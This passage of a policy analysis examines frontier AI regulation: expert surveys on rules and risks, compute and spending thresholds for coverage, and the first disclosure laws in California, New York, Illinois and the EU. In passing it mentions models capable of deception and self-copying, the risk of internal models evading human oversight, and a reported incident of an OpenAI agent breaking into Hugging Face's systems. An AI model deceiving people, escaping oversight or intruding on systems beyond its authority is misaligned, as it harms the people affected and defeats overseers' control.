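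| Options | 27 measures | 11 broad categories |
| Harm considered | Four areas of systemic risk, including discrimination | Catastrophes |
| Main judgment | Effectiveness under a competent regulator | Desirability and feasibility |
| Kind of audit | Outside audit of a model before release | Mandatory audits |

The difference in the main judgment could by itself produce the disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that well-enforced audits would prevent 10 units of harm and disclosure incentives only 3. Experts who assume good enforcement will rank audits first. But if the government has a 20 percent chance of adopting audits and enforcing them well, and an 80 percent chance of doing so for disclosure incentives, the expected benefit is 2 units for audits and 2.4 for the incentives, so the order reverses. The same expert could therefore give either ranking without changing her views,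 depending on whether she was assuming good enforcement. Audits would rank first again if their chance rose above 24 percent.

But this does not explain everything, because RAND's panel was also unsure whether most of the measures were desirable. Even if Congress were willing to require audits, there could still be reasons to object to them. The auditors may have no sound tests to apply, in which case a pass could create false confidence. Smaller developers may also find the cost harder to bear than their large competitors do, which would entrench the large companies, as Anderljung and colleagues warned.

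Politics also changed between the two studies. In August 2024 the AI Act had just come into force in Europe, and California's legislature was close to passing SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. Experts had reason to imagine a regulator with real powers. By February 2025 Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

The kinds of audit also differ. Uuk and colleagues specified an outside audit of a model before release, which is close to an independent evaluation. A mandatory audit could instead be a yearly examination of how the whole company handles risk. An expert might support one and see little value in the other.

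Since all these things changed at once, the two results don't show how much each one contributed. Researchers could test the effect of staffing by describing one audit proposal in detail to a group of experts and splitting them at random. Half would assume a well-staffed regulator, and the rest would assume the agencies that exist today. If the first half rated the proposal much higher, legislators would know to build up an agency before requiring audits. If both halves rated it low, more staff would not be enough to fix the proposal.

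Despite the disagreement, measures that get information from AI companies did well in both studies. Incident reporting had the highest agreement among the 76 experts, and incentives to find and disclose risks were among the two best categories for the 24. The two groups differed on whether the law should compel companies to provide the information. These results give legislators modest support for making their first rule about information, from two groups that had quite different expectations of government.

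### Ranking the dangers

The largest of the recent expert studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), assesses risks rather than regulations. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in its three-round Delphi survey. They estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause various levels of harm over the following five years, and judged who was most exposed to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it. Earlier researchers had condensed the 24 risks from 1,725 entries in 74 existing frameworks.

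Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied for first, each averaging 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or the model's own conduct. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or countries racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. The other risks in the top five were weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information.

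On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4 percent) and from competitive dynamics at 16.6 percent (12.0 to 21.6 percent). The intervals reflect uncertainty about the average opinion, not how far that opinion might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues state that the figures summarize belief and are not calibrated to how often such events happen.

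The experts judged that if organizations and governments carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the risks overlap. If they were independent, with exactly a 10 percent chance for each of the 18 and 5 percent for each of the other six, it would be 1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6, or about 89 percent. If they overlapped so completely that every catastrophe belonged to the largest category, it would be 21.5 percent. The risks certainly overlap to some extent. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system helping someone to make a bioweapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. But the list gives no way to choose a figure between 21.5 and 89 percent, so a legislator cannot use it to judge how urgent the whole problem is.

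The definition of a catastrophe also covers very different events. More than a million deaths would qualify, and so would more than $100 billion in financial losses or an equally large intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, but a million deaths would be over 500 times its death toll. Two experts could therefore both answer 10 percent while one was thinking of a very expensive computer failure and the other of a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They also mention an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent. That doesn't conflict with their results, because extinction is a far more extreme outcome.

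The experts also estimated the risks in a world with pragmatic mitigations in place. The number of risks with more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fell from 18 to five. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. The drop suggests that the experts expected precautions to help somewhat, but every risk remained above 5 percent. The change in the count probably looks bigger than it is, because a risk could cross the threshold by going from 11 percent to 9 percent. The estimates cover a package of measures, so they don't show how much audits, incident reporting or any other single rule would help.

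Turning a ranking of risks into a ranking of rules requires knowing how much each rule would reduce each risk. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, the international risk management standard, which advises organizations to put effort into risks in proportion to their expected harm. Following that advice could lead a legislator to pick the wrong rule first. Suppose one risk has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the best available rule would remove a twentieth of it, while another has a 10 percent chance and a rule would remove half. The first rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and the second by 5. If the two rules cost the same, the second should come first, even though it addresses the smaller risk. Competitive dynamics may be an example of a large risk with few good remedies, since one country's law does not bind developers in another.

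The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The survey defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. These findings support laws aimed at a few developers over laws aimed at millions of users. They don't help us choose between a disclosure law and a licensing law, because both are aimed at developers.

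### What security officials fear

AI researchers and policy specialists fill most of these panels, but the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed people who might have to respond to an attack. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports the main findings as IST's staff and outside contributors presented them. The respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and officials still serving in the US government, and 93 percent of them had worked on AI policy in some form. They answered 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

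Most respondents expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, within a few years. More than half put the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they considered acceptable. That count includes anyone whose estimate equaled the acceptable level, so the share who found the risk too high could be smaller than half.

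The respondents agreed more strongly about biological weapons. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who contributed to the survey, reported that 70 percent said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that such weapons will be developed, and 33 percent said it will within two to three years. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so the two groups must overlap. If the 70 percent includes all of the 33 percent, only 37 percent think AI already increases the risk. That would matter to a legislator deciding whether a rule on dangerous biological abilities can wait.

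The respondents' level of agreement surprised Hopkins, who had found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Estimating the risk requires knowing who might want a weapon, which security officials know more about, and how hard it is to make one, which laboratory scientists know more about. The difference in agreement shows how much a survey's results can depend on which professions count as expert.

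The timing probably mattered here too. The survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and Project Glasswing, its program for using AI to find software flaws. It closed shortly before an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IST's Mariami Tkeshelashvili advised readers to keep both events in mind.

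The published findings do not rank regulations. At the launch panel, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from AI, made three recommendations for policymakers. He wanted a program to get defensive AI tools to poorly funded organizations such as water utilities and rural power companies, detailed talks with China, and a search for what the executive branch could do under its existing powers, because Congress is slow. These were his own views, and none of them requires a new duty on frontier developers. Someone who is very worried about AI may still think that the most urgent step lies outside frontier regulation.

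### How much weight expert opinion can bear

The surveys are less independent of one another than they appear. The many authors on the MIT-hosted study by Saeri and colleagues include Elie Alhajjar, who helped run RAND's study, and Tkeshelashvili, who presented IST's. They also include Stephen Casper and Marta Ziosi, whose own papers argue for rules that produce information. Many of the authors also took part as experts. This is not improper, since the field is small and the study treated individual answers anonymously. But agreement between surveys that draw on the same community is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had never read each other's work.

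People also choose whether to answer. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology has little reason to spend hours estimating the chance that it will kill a million people, so a panel of volunteers is likely to contain a higher share of worried people than the field as a whole. Recruiting more people in the same way would not correct for that.

Even a perfectly representative group of experts could be wrong about whether a rule works. In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often came before sudden death. The reasoning was sensible, and the drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats. But in a trial reported in 1989, patients taking two of the drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. A survey of cardiologists before the trial would have found wide support for the treatment. Similarly, auditors could sign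 statements and companies could file incident reports as intended without making a catastrophe any less likely.

A trial corrected the cardiologists, but frontier AI law has no equivalent, because legislators cannot assign developers to different laws at random and the worst harms are too rare to count. Both surveys of rules are also getting old. Experts answered them in 2024 and early 2025, before any American frontier law was in force, so their ratings were predictions about how such a law would operate.

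Future surveys could make those predictions easier to check. An expert who favors incident reporting could estimate how many reports a state will receive in a year, what share will concern events the public did not know about, and how often officials will respond. An expert who favors audits could estimate how many will find a serious breach of the developer's own safety framework. Researchers could compare the forecasts with the results a year later and give more weight to the experts who forecast well. This would show which experts understand how the rules work in practice, though it would not measure how many catastrophes the rules prevented.

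## Who a compute threshold covers

Drafters of frontier laws often define coverage first because the duties in the law depend on knowing whom they bind. The definition also determines how much work the government must do. An agency that oversees seven developers can read every safety framework closely, while one that oversees two hundred needs many more staff or a way to choose which frameworks to read closely.

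Most drafters have started with training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission began enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026 (Quartz, 2026). California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) traces the American figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used it before any model on the market had crossed it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that most supporters of SB 1047 defended the same figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had found that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP.

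Proposals for international treaties vary even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce such treaties, lists proposed thresholds from 10^22 FLOP, above which training would be licensed or monitored, to 10^27 FLOP, above which it would be illegal.

### Estimating training compute

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

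Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold but below the American one, so the developer would have duties in Europe that it would not have in California. The same model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a real model of nearly this size, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

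Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule for estimating training compute counts only those. If the hypothetical model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training it would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

An official can check the compute a developer reports against its hardware. If 16,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 percent of that speed, they take about 65 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A developer that used the chips for all 65 days but reported a tenth of this total would have to account for the other 58 days of use.

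People outside the company have a harder time estimating a model's training compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold parameter counts and training data sizes. When Epoch AI lacks these numbers, it often estimates compute from the model's test scores. In trials on models whose compute it knew, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so with an error of that size, the model's actual compute could be above the American threshold.

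A regulator can require developers to report their training compute, but someone still has to decide which computation counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation it used to generate artificial training data, and whether it should count the same work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If models one day keep learning while customers use them, it will be hard to say when training ends. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, and a model could then be covered in only one of them.

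Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its July text counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. The definition does not mention artificial data or failed runs.

### How many models and developers are above the lines

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP. It estimated that only two of them were above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, though it labels the Claude estimate speculative. Epoch AI could not tell whether another 22 models were above 10^25.

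These counts are well over a year old, and the numbers have certainly grown. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its projections that the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, separately forecasts how many models will exceed the European threshold.

| Line | Identified by June 2025 | Projected |
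|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 models, 12 developers | 103–306 models by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 models, 2 developers | About 30 models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 |

The figures for 10^26 are from Epoch AI's middle scenario. Its slower scenario gives about 10 models for 2027 and 61 for 2030, and its faster scenario gives about 80 and 528. If the computation used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will equal a tenth of the largest run in about 18 months. In the middle scenario, only about 11 models released in 2030 will have used more than a tenth of the largest run's computation.

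This is a problem for a rule that requires work on every model, such as an outside test before release. It matters less for a rule that requires one safety framework per company, because a single developer may have developed dozens of the models. Neither projection includes the number of developers, which is the figure a legislator planning a disclosure law most needs.

The growth has already become a political issue. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft bill written by Anthropic that set the threshold at 10^25 operations. He predicted in a post, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November he put the leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold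 Could Raise Costs* (2026). The forecasts support his view that coverage would grow, but "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros. Most startups could not afford such a run, even if the price has since fallen a good deal.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

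Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but governments often learn this only after a developer has trained or even released a model, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By then someone may have stolen it. A compute threshold can trigger duties before training starts, because developers plan their computing budgets in advance. The AI Act makes some use of this by requiring a developer to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

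Compute is also hard to hide, and much easier to inspect than a claim about a model's intentions. A large training run takes months, uses a lot of electricity and needs thousands of specialized chips, which very few companies make.

A compute threshold also exempts small companies, because only a rich developer can afford enough compute to cross it. Belfield expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what a covered developer spends on the model. A rule based on capability might apply to a university group with no compliance staff that made a small but capable model.

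A compute threshold is useful only if compute is related to danger. The link comes from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models perform predictably better when developers train larger ones on more data. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2 and could do far more. Belfield explicitly assumes this trend will continue, and accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms broke it.

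Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommended using it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which precautions a developer must take. An airport metal detector similarly stops many harmless people, but inconveniences them only slightly because it leads only to a search.

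### How far the proxy has weakened

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who published the main critique of compute thresholds in 2024, thinks even a threshold used as a filter needs a more stable link between compute and risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling that link "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so she considers fixed thresholds likely to fail.

Algorithms keep improving, so a given ability takes less computation every year. If the requirement halved annually, for example, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. A developer could then build a model with that ability without coming under any of the American laws.

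In Epoch AI's checks, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, though its training took 7.9 × 10^24, just under the European line. DeepSeek-v2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 times its actual compute. Qwen's gap is within the method's normal error, while DeepSeek's is about twice the average. These results suggest that compute still roughly predicts ability among models of about the same age, but not precisely enough to be very informative about a model near the line.

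A bigger shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act originally had a clause covering distilled models, but the legislature removed it in March 2026 when it adopted California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

Another change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. One consequence, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that a smaller share of training compute goes into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. When legislators first considered compute thresholds, people expected pretraining to use about 99 percent of training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20 percent,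 and they expected that share to rise. A law can account for this by counting the compute used in those stages, as the FRONTIER Act does.

The other consequence is harder to fix. Reasoning models get some of their ability from inference compute, the computation done when a model is used, and they do better when given more of it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews the existing thresholds, found that none of them attaches any duty to inference. It suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10^24 operations match one trained with 10^26. That hundredfold difference is an illustration rather than a measurement, but the effect is real. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference alongside training for this reason.

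Counting inference compute toward a statutory threshold would be awkward because a developer knows its training compute when the run ends, but inference compute depends on how long each customer lets the model work. A customer with a large budget could push a model over the threshold months after release, perhaps without the developer noticing.

The best evidence that reasoning models have made training compute a weaker proxy for capability comes from people who rely on that proxy. Epoch AI does not use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as o1, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o3-mini, a small model that was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10^25 operations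 also includes none from DeepSeek, although Sexton counted DeepSeek among the seven makers of frontier models in May 2026. DeepSeek may have trained a much larger model between the list and Sexton's count.

These failures are less serious for the leading American companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed today's thresholds, and a company that trains one such model becomes a frontier developer. But the July text of the FRONTIER Act requires a developer's safety framework to cover each of its frontier models, so a smaller model, such as a successor to o3-mini, could fall outside the framework even though its developer was covered.

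The regulator should also raise the threshold as budgets grow, because more models will cross it without being near the frontier, and lower it as algorithms improve, because dangerous models may appear below it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. That protects companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach, but only Congress could lower the threshold if a dangerous model were trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

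### What experts made of it in 2024

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements on where and how to set such thresholds, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

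Respondents disagreed most about the statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute. Its average rating was 0.28, close to neutral, and its standard deviation was 0.97, only slightly above the next highest, 0.958. Capability thresholds were more popular, with an average of 1.13.

Experts were clearer about how to use a compute threshold if there is one. They agreed that nobody should use it as the only basis for deciding that a model poses an unacceptable risk (1.20). They gave moderate support to using it to identify models that need further scrutiny (0.68), which is Heim and Koessler's position. They also agreed, on average, that a developer whose model exceeds the threshold should assess its risks further (0.97) and notify an independent public body (0.79).

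The largest reported gap between private-sector experts and other respondents was over using compute to select models for scrutiny, which averaged −0.17 in the private sector and 0.79 among the rest. The private-sector average is close to neutral, so industry was more unenthusiastic than hostile. The result is uncertain because only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector and the researchers picked out the widest gaps from a long list of statements.

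Private-sector experts were less worried than others that weak evaluations make capability thresholds hard to apply (0.67 against 1.46). This gives a little support to the suspicion that companies prefer capability tests because they would run the tests themselves. But these experts may know more about how good the evaluations are, and they were also less keen on having developers notify a public body after crossing a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

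The survey ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024, just as o1 came out, so few respondents can have had time to consider what reasoning models meant for compute thresholds. Support for these thresholds might well be lower if the survey were repeated today.

### Tests based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for an entity-based threshold, such as a set amount of yearly spending on AI research or computing. American law already regulates banks and insurers as entities, because their products change faster than any list of risky products could.

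The proposal to regulate AI companies based on their spending rests on two main arguments. First, a spending test still works when developers find a new way to train models. Second, a law aimed at the company can also cover dangers that don't depend on any one model's properties, such as an employee who sabotages a safety system or a rival who steals a secret algorithm. The proposal estimates that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and it leaves open how strict their duties should be.

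Spending thresholds also have definitional problems, because companies have some freedom in how they record spending and can divide themselves into subsidiaries. The FRONTIER Act addresses both problems by counting AI spending regardless of how the company treats it for tax or financial reporting, and by adding up the spending of affiliated companies.

The bill combines a compute threshold with revenue and spending thresholds. A developer must first have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. It is "large" if over the previous three years it also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, which would face the heaviest duties, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending threshold is $10 billion.

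*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a simpler two-part test. It would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The spending requirement would exclude a small company that cheaply adapts someone else's large model. ARI would have the regulator review the compute figure on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

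Requiring a developer to meet both tests can only shrink the group a law covers. This addresses the complaint that compute thresholds burden small firms, but not Hooker's worry about capable models below the compute threshold. To address that worry, a legislature would have to cover developers that meet either test, which none of these American proposals does.

### Tests based on capability

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks and update it as models change. European law already takes some account of capability. Crossing the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model is covered, which the developer can rebut by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

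A pure capability test would be the most accurate if the tests were good, but a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied. The law would therefore already have to require some developers to run tests. Otherwise, a careful developer that found dangerous abilities would have duties that a careless one avoided by never looking. The European method avoids this problem by using a model's compute to determine who must test it, then allowing exemptions based on capability.

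Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Dangerous abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

### Whom each test would miss

Four hypothetical developers show where the tests differ. An established lab has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $10 billion a year and spends $8 billion a year on AI. A research lab has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends $1.5 billion a year, but it uses the model internally and has no revenue. An efficient developer has reached similar abilities with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $300 million and spends $400 million. A distiller has used 10^24 FLOP and $10 million to copy much of a leading model's ability into a small one. Each of the first three spends more than $100 million a year on training.

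| Test | Established lab | Research lab | Efficient developer | Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| California's test for large developers: 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| ARI: 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in yearly training costs | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed |
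| FRONTIER Act: "large" developer | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Spending alone, with the line at $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Capability | If tested | If tested | If tested | If tested |

The research lab is the most troubling omission. It has one of the most powerful models in the example, but it is exempt from the main duties in California and in the FRONTIER Act only because it sells nothing. Revenue is a fair measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a lab with $1.5 billion to spend can afford it too. Legislators who worry about internal deployment could fix this by dropping the revenue condition and keeping the spending condition.

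No practical threshold on compute or money will cover someone who distills an existing model, because a threshold low enough to do so would also cover thousands of harmless companies. It may be better to regulate the developer of the original model, who can notice when somebody collects the model's answers in bulk.

Whether the law covers the efficient developer depends on where the legislature sets the compute threshold, and the right threshold depends on how burdensome the duty is. If developers above the threshold only have to send the government a short notice, covering a few dozen models unnecessarily does little harm, and 10^25 FLOP is easy to defend. If each model needs a long outside audit, the same threshold would waste a great deal of scarce expertise. One statute could set a low threshold for notification and a higher one for more burdensome duties. The experts whom Schuett and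 colleagues surveyed disagreed with having a single compute threshold (−0.53), but they were nearly neutral about having at least two (0.24), and unusually many answered that they did not know.

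## What the first disclosure laws have produced

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework for the whole company and a transparency report on each new model. California's duties took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require frameworks from 1 January 2028. Nearly all the American evidence available in early December 2026 therefore comes from eleven months under California's law. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

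### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects. These include the level of ability at which the developer would consider a model potentially catastrophic, what it does when a model reaches that level, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also cover models used inside the company, including the risk that one of them evades human oversight.

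All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. It must also involve a model helping someone with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping control. A chatbot that slightly worsened the mental health of a million users would fall outside the definition, so its developer could leave the problem out of the framework.

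The transparency report has two tiers. Every frontier developer must state basic facts about each new model on release, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law dropped SB 1047's requirement to disclose testing. Readers may therefore learn that a developer tested whether its model could help make a pathogen and judged the risk acceptable, but not what the testers asked the model to do.

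Developers may also black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must explain what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

A third set of documents stays confidential. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. New York and Illinois have copied this duty, but developers there need the state agency's agreement to use a different schedule.

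The law's penalty section lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Smaller developers must also publish basic reports and report serious incidents. The hypothetical research lab in the previous section, which has a very powerful model and no revenue, would not have to publish a transparency report unless it released the model. If it released the model without a report, it would break the law, but the penalty section would not apply to it.

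### How New York, Illinois and the EU differ

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. As passed, it would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators had agreed to change it, and in March 2026 she signed a replacement modeled on California's law. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the first version and contains no ban on risky releases.

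Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 similarly lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. In New York at least, the bargaining removed the rule for judging a developer's conduct but kept the rules requiring the developer to describe it.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
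| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Main reader of the framework | Public | Public | Public and an outside auditor | The EU's AI Office |
| Statement of identity and ownership | None | Every two years | Every year, from January 2027 | None of this kind |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
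| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes | Through a general EU directive |

California asks developers to describe how they "approach" the ten subjects, while New York asks them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them, a seemingly minor difference that may prove important. New York also sets up an office within its Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write rules and add reporting duties. California's Office of Emergency Services has no general power of this kind. If a company publishes a vague framework in California, the attorney general can argue that it is not the "compliant document" the law requires. The only other remedy would be for the legislature to amend the law.

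Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its requirement of a yearly outside audit, which neither of the other states has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that researchers can compare many reports without copying them by hand. The Act sets no separate start date for transparency reports, but these must summarize assessments made under a framework that the Act does not require until 2028. This should matter little in practice, since California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

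That overlap limits how much each new state law adds. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live. If so, the detail New York requires would improve the framework that Californians read, while a fourth state that copied California's wording would produce hardly any new information.

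European law sends more of the information to officials. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide completed in July 2025, sets out one way to do so. A company that signs the code gives the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but it has to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore see more than Californian officials, who receive no unredacted framework, but the public may see less than it does in California.

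The laws differ far more in their penalties than in the paperwork they require. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California, while the European maximum is $300 million. The developer could treat California's fine as a minor expense. The state laws must therefore rely mostly on embarrassment and on the chance that plaintiffs will cite a broken promise in other lawsuits.

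### Promises that developers write for themselves

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that proposed a compute-and-spending test for coverage, thinks the most important thing missing from these laws is a requirement that a developer's safety practices be adequate for the risks. No law in force includes one, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. A developer has to say what it does and then do it, but an inadequate framework can satisfy both conditions. ARI wants government to set the standard, with developers contributing expertise but not making the final decision.

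The claim is too broad if it includes Europe, where the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks. It is accurate for the three American states, and their laws also create a bad incentive for developers to make fewer precise promises. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. The first promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model for two weeks before release, and the second promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". Both release a model after three days of outside testing. The first has broken its own framework and could owe $1 million, while the second owes nothing.

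ARI adds that all three leading developers have recently retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them. It names no cases, but public examples show which lapses a disclosure law can prevent. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users about three weeks before publishing a model card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. SB 53 would now forbid this for any model above its compute threshold, because developers must publish the transparency report no later than they release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. SB 53 would allow that change. The developer has 30 days to publish a material revision and its justification, so it could release a model under the weaker terms before publishing them.

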